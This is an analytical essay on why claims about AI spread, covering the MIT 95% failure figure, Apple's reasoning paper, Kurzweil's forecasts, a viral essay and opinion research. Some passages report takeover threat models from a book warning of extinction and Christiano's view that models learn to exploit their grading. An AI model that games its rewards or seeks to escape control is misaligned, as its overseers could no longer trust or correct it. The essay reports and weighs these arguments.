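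Few readers could check the report because, according to Wiblin, the link to it led to a form that asked for personal details and a reason for wanting a copy. But some journalists had a copy by the next day, 19 August, when Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quoted it. They could have seen from the report's chart that most organisations had never run a pilot of a specialised tool.

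Technology shares fell the same day. The Nasdaq Composite lost 1.4%, its largest one-day fall since 1 August, while Nvidia lost 3.5% and the software company Palantir 9.4%, according to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks Hit By Concerns Over Future of AI Boom*. *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of ‘bubble’ in AI* (Nolan, 2025) linked the fall to the MIT figure and to OpenAI's Sam Altman warning of a bubble a few days earlier. It also quoted a market commentary that offered a simpler reason: shares had risen a long way and investors thought they were due to drop.

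Nobody can tell from one day's prices how much the report contributed. The fall was also small. Fortune (2025) reported that the Nasdaq 100 lost 0.16% over August while the broader S&P 500 gained 3.56%. Scheid and Sabater (2025) found that an index of 61 American AI companies fell by about 1% that month. Wiblin's statement that the study "moved markets" is therefore stronger than the evidence supports.

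Criticism of the report appeared within three weeks. On 4 September, BigDATAwire's *MIT Report Flags 95% GenAI Failure Rate, But Critics Say It Oversimplifies* (2025) described complaints that the 95% figure had no clear calculation behind it and that the report counted modest benefits as failure. Critics also questioned the project's neutrality. Challapally and colleagues had concluded that companies should buy tools that learn and remember, and named NANDA's own technology as part of the answer. The BigDATAwire article still opened with the statement that 95% of companies' pilots never reach regular use.

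### Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking"

A better-made study had set off a similar argument in June. Six researchers at Apple tested reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of working before they answer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted problems they could make harder one step at a time. They also wanted to avoid standard mathematics tests, whose answers a model may have seen in training. They chose four puzzles:

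- **Tower of Hanoi.** The player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 255 for eight disks.
- **Checker Jumping.** The player swaps n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space, in at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing.** Actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
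- **Blocks World.** The player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Each model tried each size of puzzle 25 times, and software checked every move. Ordinary language models did as well as or better than reasoning models on easy puzzles. Reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones, and both kinds scored zero on the hardest. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, reasoning models wrote out less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the exact procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping made no real difference.

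Press coverage went further than these results. The Guardian's *Advanced AI suffers ‘complete accuracy collapse’ in face of complex problems* (2025) called the paper "pretty devastating" in its subheading. Live Science described it as a major blow to Apple's competitors. Shojaee and colleagues had written of possible "fundamental barriers" to general reasoning, but admitted that their puzzles covered only a narrow part of it.

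In the best-known technical reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, so the models had scored zero on puzzles that cannot be solved. He also argued that long answers would exceed the limit of 64,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces. A move takes about ten tokens, so the 32,767 moves for 15 disks would need over 300,000. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, the models nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

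In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and every Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks. They replied that the models had already failed at much smaller sizes. Eight disks need about 2,550 tokens, far below the limit, and the models typically made their first wrong move around move 40. They also mostly failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Lawsen concedes that most models failed before they reached the limit and suggests that they chose to cut long answers short, but that can't easily explain why they failed an 11-move puzzle.

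Small errors adding up may explain some of the sudden collapse. Lawsen calculates that a model that gets 99.9% of tokens right would produce 10,000 tokens without a mistake less than 0.005% of the time. Shojaee and colleagues tested one model, DeepSeek-R1, without randomness in its word choice, and it still collapsed. This rules out randomness as the main cause, but a model without it can still make mistakes at a steady rate.

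The larger disagreement is about what counts as reasoning. Lawsen thinks a model that can write a program to solve the puzzle has understood it. Shojaee and colleagues compare writing the program to using software in an exam on doing integration by hand. Their results are good evidence that models in early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long or unfamiliar sequences of steps, but much weaker evidence that such models can't reason.

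Lawsen meant the reply to Apple as a joke. Anthropic's model Claude Opus did most of the writing. The first version contained mathematical errors, but it went viral among people who thought it refuted Apple. In Kellogg (2025), Lawsen recalls a researcher saying that conference reviewers regularly receive papers of about that quality. A machine-learning reading group in Austin discussed it as serious work by Anthropic researchers. Shin (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, published a correction in late November, more than five months after the joke appeared.

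People who like AI had therefore spread an unreliable paper that suited them, although it was right about the impossible puzzle. The Apple paper's defenders also had a large audience. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus says about 90,000 people read his answers to the paper's critics.

Some writers judged the paper without regard to whose side it helped. One who doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence still faulted its choice of puzzles in a June 2025 essay, reposted as Conffab's *The illusion of “The Illusion of Thinking”* (2026). In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Willison (2025) saw the paper as a more thorough version of the trick questions that people had long used to expose language models' failings.

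### Why did these claims spread in the summer of 2025?

In March 2025 the journalist Max Read described how talk about AI had changed since ChatGPT's release. Enthusiasm dominated most of 2023. When the promised economic transformation didn't arrive, a backlash followed, and for many people AI came to stand for a technology industry with too much power. By early 2025 Read saw a backlash against the backlash, with the discussion shifting slightly in AI's favour. Models had become more reliable, more people had found uses for them, and well-known columnists were telling sceptics to take AI seriously.

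The Apple paper appeared when technology companies were presenting reasoning models as a step towards human-level AI, and it seemed to contradict them. If Read was right, this was not an especially hostile moment for AI. Apparently a critique can also do well by challenging a new hope, because it gives sceptics an answer when they need one, as Williams's account would predict.

By August the mood was worse. OpenAI released the long-awaited GPT-5 on 7 August, and many users complained that it was a smaller advance than they had expected. Altman made his remark about a bubble a week later, and Fortune published its story a few days after that. People disappointed by GPT-5 would have easily believed that companies were disappointed too.

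In *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, Kahn (2025) thought investors were looking for reasons to sell. Altman's remark was about private start-ups, whose shares the public can't buy, but traders applied it to companies on the stock market. Kahn also pointed to similar findings that had not hurt share prices. In 2023 the consulting firm Capgemini found that 88% of AI pilots never reached regular use, and earlier in 2025 S&P Global found that companies had abandoned 42% of generative AI pilots.

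Capgemini's result is a useful comparison because it was nearly as gloomy as NANDA's but came out in a year of enthusiasm about AI. Mood was not the only difference, though, since Capgemini lacked MIT's name and "zero return" is a harsher verdict than a pilot that goes no further. Kahn's examples also don't show that a sound critique was ignored, because a little-known survey may be badly made. The best evidence for that would be a large, careful, critical study that journalists ignored while AI was in favour.

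The NANDA report itself allows a closer comparison. On 19 August, a day after its story about the failure claim, Fortune (2025) covered the report's finding that workers at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, often without approval. Both claims came from the same small study and had the same MIT label, but the favourable one doesn't seem to have spread nearly as far. That fits the idea that the mood favoured bad news about AI, although the failure story also came first and was easier to repeat in one sentence.

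The mood explanation becomes circular if the only sign of a hostile mood is that hostile claims are spreading. To avoid this, researchers could collect a few dozen studies of AI, both favourable and critical, and measure the tone of AI news in the two weeks before each came out. Experts would rate each study's methods without seeing its results. If the mood matters, critical studies released after hostile news should get more coverage than equally good ones released after hopeful news.

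During 2026 it became harder to argue that AI doesn't work. In July, Quanta Magazine (2026) looked back at how quickly the evidence had changed. Soon after Apple's critique, reasoning models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Then researchers at the Santa Fe Institute found that models could use superficial shortcuts to do well on visual puzzles designed to test reasoning. Doubts had shifted from whether models get the right answer to how they get it. Models have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, so the broadest reading of the Apple paper, that such systems can't really reason, is now very hard to defend.

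Commentators also became more willing to attack capability sceptics. Wiblin's podcast, The Argument's article on Zitron, and Luu's review of Zitron's predictions all came out in the same year. But the public did not become friendlier to AI, and opposition to data centres grew. People may have found different reasons for their hostility, such as jobs and electricity bills. A report that 95% of AI projects fail might get less attention in late 2026 than it did in August 2025, while an equally weak report about data centres and household bills might get more.

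### Does bad news spread best?

Both the 95% figure and the Apple paper were bad news for AI companies, so perhaps they spread because people pay more attention to bad news of any kind. The mood would then matter much less.

The best-known evidence for this comes from Upworthy, a website that tested several headlines for the same story on its visitors. In 2023 Claire Robertson and colleagues (not the Robertson who studied Google Search) found that people were more likely to click on headlines with more negative words. Because the story was the same and visitors were shown headlines at random, the wording must have caused the difference.

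A larger study, *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak, 2025), found a different pattern on Facebook. The researchers collected 6.1 million posts published between January 2020 and April 2024 by 97 news organisations in the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Poland, France and Spain. They trained a language model to label each post as negative or not, then compared how people responded. Their statistical model accounted for differences between outlets and dates, so that a few very active outlets would not skew the result.

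| Response | Negative posts compared with others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions, such as likes | 15% fewer | 7% to 23% fewer |
| Comments | 13% fewer | 4% to 21% fewer |
| Shares | No clear difference | Not significant |

The drop was slightly larger for political news, where negative posts received 17% fewer reactions and 18% fewer comments. Only about one post in eight was negative, and these posts received between 10% and 13% of all reactions, comments and shares. Negative news therefore did not dominate people's attention on these pages.

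Both results can be true. People may click on a grim headline without wanting to "like" it, and Talaga and colleagues did not measure clicks. They also compared different stories, whereas the Upworthy tests compared different headlines for the same story. A post about a fatal accident may get few comments because there is little to say about it, but a more alarming headline could still bring it more readers.

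Shares matter most for a claim like NANDA's, because they bring it to people who weren't looking for it. Negative posts were not generally shared more than others. Talaga and colleagues cite other research in which people shared links to negative articles more often, particularly articles about their political opponents, so the evidence is mixed. But bad news clearly doesn't always spread further, and something else about the 95% figure probably helped it spread.

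News that is bad for AI companies can be good news for the reader. An illustrator who hopes that image generators will fail may be delighted to learn that 95% of AI projects fail. If such readers shared the story because it pleased them, its popularity had little to do with a preference for negative news. The model that Talaga and colleagues trained labels a post as negative or not without accounting for who is reading it, so it can't detect when a negative story pleases a reader.

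### What does a study's fame say about its quality?

Fame is evidence that a study is sound only if sound work spreads more easily than unsound work, though many people reasonably assume that a famous study has survived some checking. The same condition applies to a popular article predicting an AI crash.

If people share whatever suits the mood without checking it, then among studies that suit the mood, fame is not evidence of quality. For example, there might be 200 such studies of AI, half of them sound and half not. Because nobody checks, the same number of each kind will become famous, say 20 sound studies and 20 unsound ones. A reader who hears about one of these 40 has a 50% chance of getting a sound study, the same as if they had picked one of the 200 at random.

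Now suppose that editors and readers do some checking, so that sound studies are twice as likely to spread. Then 20 sound studies and 10 unsound ones become famous, and the chance that a famous study is sound rises to 20 ÷ 30, or 67%. The table adds a case in which unsound studies spread more easily, and a more sceptical reader who thinks only one study in five is sound:

| How often studies become famous | Chance that a famous study is sound, starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
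|---|---|---|
| Sound and unsound equally often | 50% | 20% |
| Sound twice as often | 67% | 33% |
| Unsound twice as often | 33% | 11% |

Unsound studies may well have an advantage in getting attention, because small samples produce surprising numbers more often. If 15% of organisations had really succeeded with specialised AI tools, a random survey of 52 would still find three or fewer successes about 4% of the time. A random survey of 5,000 would almost never find a rate that low. Journalists looking for the most striking figure will therefore tend to pick small surveys, even if they have no opinion about AI.

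Hearing the same claim from several outlets adds little evidence if they all copied it from one place, and shared mistakes are a good sign of copying. Wiblin found that Forbes and Harvard Business Review had repeated Fortune's account, including its inflated sample. Seeing the 95% figure in all three therefore gave a reader little more reason to believe it than seeing it in Fortune alone.

The prevailing mood can mislead people even if every famous study is sound. Suppose there are 100 sound studies with critical findings and 100 with favourable ones. In a hostile period, 20 of the critical studies become famous but only five of the favourable ones. Someone who follows the news will find that 80% of the studies they hear about are critical of AI, although the full set is evenly divided. Checking the famous studies won't reveal the problem, because each one is sound. The reader would have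 to look for the favourable studies that got little attention, or for the critical ones in a hopeful period.

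## Do promoters and catastrophe warners gain audiences in the same way?

People who like AI also repeat flattering statistics without checking them, such as the claim that 86% of Ray Kurzweil's predictions have come true. Kurzweil, an American inventor and one of the best-known promoters of AI, has forecast rapid technological progress since the 1980s.

### Where Kurzweil's 86% comes from

The 86% figure comes from Kurzweil's own grading. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he graded 147 forecasts for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which he wrote in the 1990s. He called 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and three wrong. The 86% combines the first two groups.

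He graded himself leniently. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he marked this as true because people carried devices in their shirt pockets and wore iPods on their sleeves. He also counted some forecasts that had not come true as essentially correct because he thought they were only a few years away.

In a 2022 review of well-known futurists, Luu found that four of 59 forecasts by Kurzweil were correct, or 7%. With some doubtful cases included, the count was seven of 62. Luu later wrote that these were the exact predictions Kurzweil had supposedly got 86% right, but the 86% figure is for a different list. Luu had graded a Wikipedia list, with deadlines as late as 2019, that Kurzweil's business partner, Peter Diamandis, cited in support of the 86%.

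Luu's grading was as strict as Kurzweil's was lenient. Kurzweil predicted that neural networks and genetic algorithms would be widely used by 2019. Neural networks were common by then, but Luu marked the prediction wrong because both parts had to be true.

Stuart Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) is the best check on the 86%. It reports how two groups of volunteers rated the same book's forecasts for 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false.

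| Who graded | Forecasts | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% entirely or essentially correct | 2%, with another 12% partially correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009, from the same book | 42% of ratings true or weakly true | 46% false or weakly false |
| A second group of volunteers | The same 172 | 30% of ratings true or weakly true | 57% false or weakly false |
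| Luu | 59 from Wikipedia's list, for dates up to 2019 | 7% | 93% |

According to the volunteers' ratings, Kurzweil overstated his accuracy by a factor of two or three, but it was still much higher than 7%. Luu distrusts such totals, partly because volunteers could skip forecasts.

A percentage also doesn't show which forecasts mattered. Luu found that Kurzweil's correct forecasts tended to be dull, such as that the world economy would not collapse by 2019. The Wikipedia list left out a famous success, that a computer would beat the best human at chess by 2000, and a famous failure, that life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year by about 2011. Kurzweil's most important forecast, made in 1999, was that AI would reach human level by 2029. The deadline hasn't passed, but AI has since solved open problems in mathematics, and the forecast looks far more plausible than it did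 then.

The 86% figure is still used to sell things. In *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*, Diamandis (2026) put it in the headline of a newsletter inviting readers to spend five hours with Kurzweil. To get one of the 100 places, a reader had to buy 100 copies of Diamandis's new book, so a full room would mean 10,000 sales. Diamandis said he wanted a bestseller. An earlier IEEE Spectrum article, *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, described $15,000 nine-day courses at the two men's Singularity University and argued that Kurzweil's businesses depended on the credibility of his forecasts.

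This resembles the way Zitron's supporters cite his figures. Luu thinks both men use numbers to make their arguments look credible, and that both arguments fail when someone who knows the subject checks the numbers. Armstrong's results had been public for 13 years when Diamandis sent his invitation. But nobody has tested whether Kurzweil's readers know about the lower scores, or would care.

### An essay people sent to their families

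Matt Shumer reached a far larger audience in two days. He runs OthersideAI, which makes an AI writing assistant. On 10 February 2026, he posted a 5,000-word essay on X. It had more than 20 million views within a day, according to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*. By the second morning it had 73 million, although QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn’t Trying to Scare You* (2026) cautions that X's view counts are not always reliable.

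In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) compared the moment to February 2020, when most people had not yet noticed the coronavirus. He wrote that AI could now do the technical part of his job, and that he could describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for hours and come back to a finished product. He expected the same disruption to reach other industries quickly, and urged people to prepare.

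The essay is hard to place in one camp, because Shumer praised AI like a promoter and frightened people like a catastrophe warner, though about jobs and not extinction. Each camp found something to object to:

- **A capability sceptic.** Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, called it "weaponized hype". He said that Shumer gave no data to show that AI could write whole complex apps without errors. Shumer had also cited measurements by the research group METR without mentioning that METR counts a model as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time.
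- **Two promoters.** Chilson and Frazier (2026), in a reply published by Fortune, agreed about AI's abilities but called the essay's tone irresponsible. They wanted Shumer to celebrate a tool that anyone can use, and complained that fear was pushing legislators to restrict it.
- **A harm critic.** Techdirt's *If You’re Going To Defend AI And Whine About Its Critics* recommended the essay for its account of how fast AI was improving, but argued that AI's defenders should be honest about its harms.

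Marcus was right that succeeding half the time is far from reliable. But Shumer's main point about programming has held up well. By that summer, agents could build Luu's regex engine with very little human help.

Marcus also said that the essay told people what they wanted to hear. That seems wrong for most of the public, since few people want to lose their jobs. The essay more likely told them what they already expected, because most Americans think AI will reduce employment. People could share an argument because it matches either what they expect or what they want.

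AI enthusiasts may have had a different reason to share the essay. Siegler, in *Love It If We Made It*, thought it worked because it was easy to digest and gave ordinary readers something to discuss over dinner. People who had been telling sceptical relatives about AI for years could now send them someone else's explanation. This resembles Williams's rationalization market, except that these readers needed an argument more for other people than for themselves.

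### The book that predicts extinction

The best-known recent warning of catastrophe is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian charity that has studied the dangers of advanced AI for many years.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers in a model until its answers score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they can't be sure what goals this process will produce. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to evolution, which favoured people who had more children but produced people who invented contraception. An AI much cleverer than humans could likewise end up with goals nobody intended.

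Such an AI would probably seek energy and raw materials that people also need. Yudkowsky and Soares say they can predict that it would defeat humanity but not how, just as a chess player can predict that a strong program will win but not which moves it will make. They also think people would get only one attempt at controlling it, because nobody could correct a mistake after losing control. They therefore want governments to agree to stop the development of superhuman AI everywhere.

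The argument depends heavily on that last step. If dangerous goals appear in weaker systems first, researchers may be able to learn from them and fix the problem in time. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a method that works on a system too weak to escape may fail on one strong enough to do so.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, reached the New York Times bestseller list. The Guardian's reviewer found the book clear but its conclusions hard to accept. New Scientist's reviewer found it readable but thought its argument was fatally flawed. In *The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying* (The Atlantic, 2025), Adam Becker objected that Yudkowsky and Soares had no scientific evidence for their central claims.

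At least some of the buyers were already worried about AI. Before publication, Soares asked readers of LessWrong, an online forum where people have discussed AI catastrophe for years, to order copies early, because early orders help a book onto bestseller lists. Diamandis wanted his own followers to do much the same. So a place on the list doesn't show that either camp persuaded anyone new. A survey of buyers before and after reading would be much better evidence.

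Worry alone can't explain the book's success either. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac they were very concerned about AI threatening human survival represents roughly 100 million adults, far more than buy any book about technology. Most people with this fear have evidently not sought out the book's argument.

Leading researchers give similar warnings. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" at the 2026 Hinton Lectures in Toronto, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, said at the same event that nobody knows how to keep superintelligence under control.

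Christiano and Hinton understand the technology far better than most commentators, so their account of how training can go wrong is worth taking seriously. But their expertise doesn't make their predicted dates reliable. Many of the experts in Tetlock's study knew their subjects well and still forecast badly.

### Do the warnings help AI companies?

The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021) for criticism that accepts an industry's boasts about its own power but presents them as dangers, which helps to spread them. In one of his main examples, critics who warned that social media platforms could control people's behaviour were repeating what the platforms told advertisers.

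On KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, the linguist Emily Bender called warnings of an AI catastrophe "another kind of AI hype", because saying that a system could kill everyone implies that it is very powerful. In her view, promoters and catastrophe warners both believe that powerful AI is inevitable and disagree only about whether the outcome will be good or bad. The sociologist Alex Hanna agreed, and added that many people in the two groups move in the same circles. In *Weighing in on AI Hype and Risk*, Stiefel wanted journalists to be more sceptical of warnings about future dangers, especially from people who stand to profit from AI.

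The suspicion that fear is good for business is reasonable when a company executive calls the next model dangerously capable while raising money to build it. It fits Yudkowsky and Soares poorly, because they want governments to stop the companies' main line of research and wrote a book to persuade people that superhuman AI is avoidable. Chilson and Frazier's complaint also counts against it. They support AI, and they dislike frightening essays because such essays lead to calls for regulation.

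The warnings may also be correct even if they suit AI companies, and rejecting them for that reason would be another case of the genetic fallacy. Bender told KQED in 2025 that AI doesn't do what its sellers say it does. That was easier to argue before models began solving famous mathematical problems. Powerful AI isn't necessarily dangerous, but people now have evidence of its power besides the companies' advertising.

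The criti-hype objection is stronger when it is about which problems get attention. Hanna would rather politicians discussed faked pornography and the use of automated systems to choose military targets than the probability of human extinction. But politicians don't have to choose, since one regulator could deal with both kinds of problem.

### What each camp gains

Every camp rewards people for being heard, in different ways:

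| Commentator | Possible rewards | Possible costs |
|---|---|---|
| AI company executive | Investment, customers and skilled staff | Disappointed customers, or regulation if people become afraid |
| Independent promoter | Book sales, speaking fees and course fees | Embarrassment if someone checks old forecasts |
| Sceptical newsletter writer | Subscriptions and media work | Ridicule from the industry, and angry readers after a change of mind |
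| Charity that warns of catastrophe | Donations and political influence | Ridicule, and lost donations if the danger seems small |
| Academic in any camp | Grants, citations and standing among colleagues | Lost standing if colleagues find mistakes |

Companies have by far the most money at stake. *Against credulous AI hype* recommends reading their model announcements as advertising, because each release follows billions of dollars in spending and could attract billions more. Test results that a company chose to publish warrant caution, but readers can judge some of its other claims by using the product.

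Charities have a less obvious version of the problem. A group that exists to prevent an AI catastrophe would struggle to raise money if it said the danger was small. But people who fear a catastrophe are the most likely to work there, so their opinions may have come before their salaries, as Zitron's seem to have come before most of his subscribers.

Academic incentives can favour either side. Vinsel argued that scholars who study a technology's effects on society have a reason to accept grand forecasts about it, since a technology expected to change everything attracts more research money. But a professor may gain more by mocking the forecasts if colleagues think they are silly.

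### Is any camp more accurate?

No study seems to compare how accurate well-known promoters, sceptics and catastrophe warners have been on the same questions. The closest is *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, in which Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) applied one set of methods to five cases: the optimistic plan for the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched AI research, Kurzweil's predictions, the sceptical arguments of the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, and Steve Omohundro's warning that advanced AI systems would tend to develop dangerous drives. They concluded that experts in general were overconfident, but one or two cases from each camp are too few to show how accurate the whole camp is.

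Luu also looked briefly at pessimistic futurists, such as Paul Ehrlich, and found them no more accurate than the optimists. Luu describes this check as informal, and most of those forecasts were not about AI.

Comparing forecasters' percentage scores would be misleading, because some forecasts are much safer than others. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a sceptic about how quickly new technology arrives, published a list of dated forecasts in January 2018 and has graded them in public since. Some say that something will happen by a certain date, and others that it will happen no earlier than one. These are much easier to check than Kurzweil's prose. But a "no earlier than" forecast comes true if nothing happens, so a cautious sceptic can build a good record without foreseeing any change. Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets when Luu reviewed them, mostly by betting against people's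 rash predictions.

Warnings of catastrophe are the hardest predictions to check against events. Yudkowsky and Soares say what will happen if someone builds superhuman AI with current methods, so human survival to date doesn't count against them. Christiano gave a three-year period but described only a risk of takeover, so three safe years wouldn't prove him wrong. Suppose a reader thinks the true risk over that period is equally likely to be 30% or 1%. If the three years pass safely, the probability that 30% was the right figure falls from 50% to 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.99), or about 41%. By contrast, a capability sceptic who says that AI will never do a certain task can be proved wrong as soon as a system does it.

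This gives catastrophe warners some protection from failed forecasts, whether or not they want it. They could reduce that protection by also predicting what will happen before any catastrophe, such as how often models will cheat on tests next year. Promoters and sceptics could make predictions on the same questions.

Comparing how many people each camp reaches is no easier, because the available figures measure different things. Shumer's 73 million views include everyone who saw the post, even those who may have seen it for only a second. A bestseller list counts copies sold, whether or not anyone read them. Zitron has far fewer subscribers than Shumer had views, but anyone who reads every issue of his newsletter reads hundreds of thousands of words a year.

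## Do critics shape public opinion or follow it?

Between 2022 and 2023, the share of Americans mainly concerned about AI rose by 14 percentage points, or more than 30 million adults. Gary Marcus and Ed Zitron had about 210,000 newsletter subscribers between them at their latest counts. Even if every subscriber were an American who turned against AI because of a newsletter, they would account for less than 1% of that rise. Zitron also began calling AI a bubble in 2024, after the rise.

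Critics can reach many more people indirectly, when journalists quote them or readers repeat their arguments to friends. But opinion could also have become more negative because of news coverage in general, politicians, people's own experience of AI, or the data centres that companies want to build near them.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What should change first | Whose opinion should change most |
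|---|---|---|
| Critics and news coverage | The amount or tone of coverage | People who read critics or follow the news |
| Politicians | What party leaders say | Leaders' supporters, who move towards them, and opponents, who move away |
| Personal experience | How people use AI at work or school | People whose own job or classes have changed |
| Local effects | A plan for a data centre, or a higher electricity bill | People who live nearby or pay the bill, and more about data centres than about AI in general |

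If critics mainly follow opinion, people should turn against AI first and look for critics afterwards, as Williams's rationalization market implies.

Several explanations for a shift in opinion can be true at once, and timing doesn't always show which ones are. After ChatGPT's release, people tried it in the same months that journalists wrote about it, so the jump in concern that followed could have come from using it, from the news coverage, or from both.

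### Do arguments about AI change people's minds?

Reading a few articles can change some opinions within an hour. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked Americans for their views on AI before and after giving them a briefing packet with excerpts from three articles. One packet, which the researchers named "Doomsday", warned of severe risks and compared AI's power with that of nuclear weapons. The 97 people who read it and passed a comprehension test became less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make AI safe.

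Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the answers. For AI's effect on society, the answers were about 147,000 times more likely if the average opinion had changed than if it hadn't. For safety testing, they were 37 times more likely. These factors don't measure how much opinions changed.

The packet did not make people more hostile to AI in every respect. The evidence favoured little or no change in whether they thought AI would replace human workers and in how much they blamed users and developers when AI causes harm. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the packet changed their views about whether humans could lose control of AI, even though it was about catastrophic risks.

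The result for safety testing is also less certain than it looks. The questions before and after the reading were different, and everyone got them in the same order, so the second set may have drawn gloomier answers regardless of the reading. People who have just read several pages of warnings may also guess what the researchers expect.

Another 718 people read neutral packets, some of which described AI in human terms, such as by saying that models "think". The human terms made little or no difference to readers' opinions. An article's content therefore seems to matter more than that kind of wording.

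A live event produced a modest change too. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physics teacher Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, both drawing out the argument and raising objections, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 completed a survey before and after. They estimated how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies carry on largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, although 61% of respondents gave the same answer both times.

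| How much people had heard of the argument | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers unsurprisingly changed their estimates the most, since the others had already heard much of the argument. But newcomers had arrived with estimates about as high as everyone else's. They apparently thought the danger was serious before they knew the case for it, which suggests that the talk gave them reasons for a fear they already had.

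The Harvard survey is weak evidence about the public. People had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median estimate beforehand was around 50%, compared with 5% in a 2023 survey of AI researchers that asked a similar question. There was no control group, and Soares was testing the effect of his own talk. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and some may have left unconvinced. Some who answered both may have felt they ought to give a higher number after hearing the speaker.

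Hoes and Gilardi (2025) avoided several of these problems in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments in 2024, they randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read five headlines with short introductions, or to read nothing. Each set of headlines was about extinction and other catastrophes, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in one newspaper's style so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

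Hoes and Gilardi found that warnings of catastrophe raised people's belief that AI could cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in their first experiment and 0.25 in their third. They mainly wanted to know whether such warnings also make people care less about present harms, as Alex Hanna and other critics fear. The only sign of this came in the second experiment, where people who read the warnings rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed significance after correction for the number of tests. The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, found no such drop. In every group in that experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

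*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, points out that these experiments don't rule out the possibility that politicians and funders neglect present harms even if the public doesn't.

Some people who campaign about AI now choose their messages with public opinion in mind. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, and that people respond more to the threat to jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. If they are right, campaigners who want an audience should follow public opinion and talk about what already worries people.

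None of these studies checked whether the changes lasted, and research on other subjects suggests that most of the effect of one exposure disappears. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that skilled human persuaders changed people's attitudes by 7.3 percentage points in a written conversation, but five to ten months later only 0.4 points remained, too little to distinguish from zero. AI persuaders had a larger effect, but it also shrank, from 12.9 points to 1.9. One frightening article or talk is therefore unlikely to change someone's opinion of AI permanently, though a weekly newsletter or years of similar headlines might.

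### Which risks does the news stress?

If news coverage shapes opinion, people should worry most about the harms they read about most often. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) looked at English-language news from 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find 16,312 articles that mentioned a harm from AI and to sort the harms into categories. An article could fall into more than one category.

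| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Social, including job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal, including privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Effects on thinking and feeling, including over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Dangerous or abusive content | 8.3% |
| Extinction or loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

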